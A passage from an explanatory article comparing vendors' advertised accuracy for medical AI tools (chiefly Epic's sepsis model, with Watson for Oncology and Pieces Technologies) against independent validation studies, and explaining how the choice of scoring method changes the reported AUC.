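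The last figure comes from a severe test. Kamran and colleagues treated a lactate test, a blood test used to look for sepsis, as a sign that staff had recognized the disease, but a doctor may order one just to check. The model also had less information so early in a patient's stay. Still, in 85 percent of sepsis cases, staff had ordered some test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition, so a model that does well only after that point is of little use.

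### The second version

In November 2022, Epic released a new version that uses a different kind of model and that hospitals can train further on their own patients' data. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time independent researchers got similar results. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan, and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits, so under the study's definition of sepsis, even the old version reached Epic's advertised range in at least one place.

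At Michigan, the researchers set the new version to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, and 13 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In the 2021 study, the old version caught 33 percent of cases with about the same share of correct alerts. Part of the improvement may come from the change in the definition of sepsis and from the exclusion of some patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model isn't reliable for them. At Michigan, these were 30 percent of all patients with sepsis. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42 percent.

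The way researchers count scores still makes a big difference. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. They scored it in two ways:

- **By patient.** For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every correct one.
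- **By prediction.** Every hour, they took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one.

If the model raises a false alarm on Monday for a patient who develops sepsis on Thursday, the first method doesn't count Monday's alarm, although a nurse still has to respond to it. Many hospitals therefore mute further alerts for a few hours after the first one. This can silence a correct alert that follows a false one, and when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

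Epic could truthfully quote 0.86 for this model and a critic 0.62, so a hospital has to ask which scores the seller counted and when.

The newer version also reached hospitals slowly. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Epic released the newer version without FDA clearance, so premarket review can't have caused the delay. Hospitals may have lacked the staff to train and test it, or may not have got round to switching.

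### Vendor figures and independent figures

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few systematic comparisons of a seller's figures with independent ones. It collected 22 studies that tested Epic's models on more than 2.3 million patients in total. The sepsis studies covered only the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

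| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Independent AUC | Independent studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

Epic's figure is higher for all six models, but by only 0.01 for two of them. Patel and colleagues count readmission among the models that clearly fell short, but its confidence interval extends to 0.73, where Epic's begins. At three hospitals in Duke University's health system, the readmission model had AUCs of 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76, about what Epic had claimed. One study of patients receiving antibiotics at home found an AUC of 0.51, which helped lower the average.

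Differences between patients also explain part of the gap for deaths within a year. Two of the three studies included only people with cancer, who are harder to tell apart by risk because so many of them are seriously ill. In the third, which covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older, the AUC was 0.82, still below Epic's 0.89, but the gap is about half as large.

The shortfall for the first sepsis model is harder to dismiss. The three studies contain 11 results, from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the low end of Epic's range.

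Epic's models mostly predict events from patient records, so these results don't show how much the makers of cleared imaging software overstate accuracy. No one seems to have made a similar comparison for cleared devices as a group. For most of these devices, a researcher couldn't base one on the FDA's public summaries, because they usually leave out sensitivity.

*AI-assisted IVF company websites*, a review of how companies advertise AI for in vitro fertilization, found that 13 providers (62 percent) promoted greater accuracy. One claimed "96% prediction accuracy", and another said that AI raised success rates by an average of 15 percent. Randomized trials have not shown that AI meaningfully improves results for patients, which undermines the claim about success rates. The accuracy figure could still be correct, because a model may predict well which embryos will develop without helping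 more patients have a baby.

### Watson for Oncology

Lists of medical AI failures often include the Epic model and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments based on a patient's records. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that hospitals around the world adopted Watson "after FDA clearance" and that it then agreed with doctors' decisions in only 33 percent of cases in Denmark and 12 percent of stomach cancer cases in China.

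The claim that the FDA cleared Watson for Oncology appears to be wrong, as there is no known 510(k), De Novo or PMA decision for it. IBM sold it as advice for cancer specialists, so it probably fell under the federal exemption for software that advises health professionals. Its failures are therefore not evidence about FDA review.

The agreement figures don't measure whether Watson or the doctors chose the better treatment. If Watson recommended a drug that Chinese hospitals don't normally use, that counted as a disagreement, whichever treatment was better. Low agreement does suggest that a hospital would get little use from the product, which is a good enough reason not to buy it.

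### A settlement over an error rate

Accuracy claims about software outside FDA review can still break consumer protection law. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate," or rate of dangerous fabrications, of less than one in 100,000. The state's investigators concluded the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain how it calculates any such figures it advertises.

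A severe-error rate below one in 100,000 is very hard to prove. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident of it. At a minute per summary, that would take 5,000 hours. A hospital that sees such a figure can reasonably ask how many summaries people checked, who checked them and what counted as severe.

### How common each fault is

Only the mismatch over AI has a measured rate. Clark and colleagues found it in 13 percent of the devices they sampled, or 19 percent if contentious cases are included. It is probably also the least harmful of the three faults, because a device detects collapsed lungs equally well whether or not its file mentions AI.

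Overstated accuracy matters more, and there is strong evidence that Epic overstated the accuracy of its first sepsis model. But most of the evidence of overstatement concerns Epic alone, and the FDA hadn't cleared its software. Independent results also roughly matched Epic's figures for three of the six models in the table, as they did for the second sepsis model. It is unknown how often the makers of cleared devices overstate accuracy, or how common advertising for unauthorized uses is, since the FDA documents such advertising in individual warning letters.

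Researchers could start to fill this gap with existing data. The English eye-screening study published results for eight products by name. Researchers could collect the figures each company advertised at the time, check that they were based on the same definition of disease and the same cutoff as the study's, and compare the two sets.
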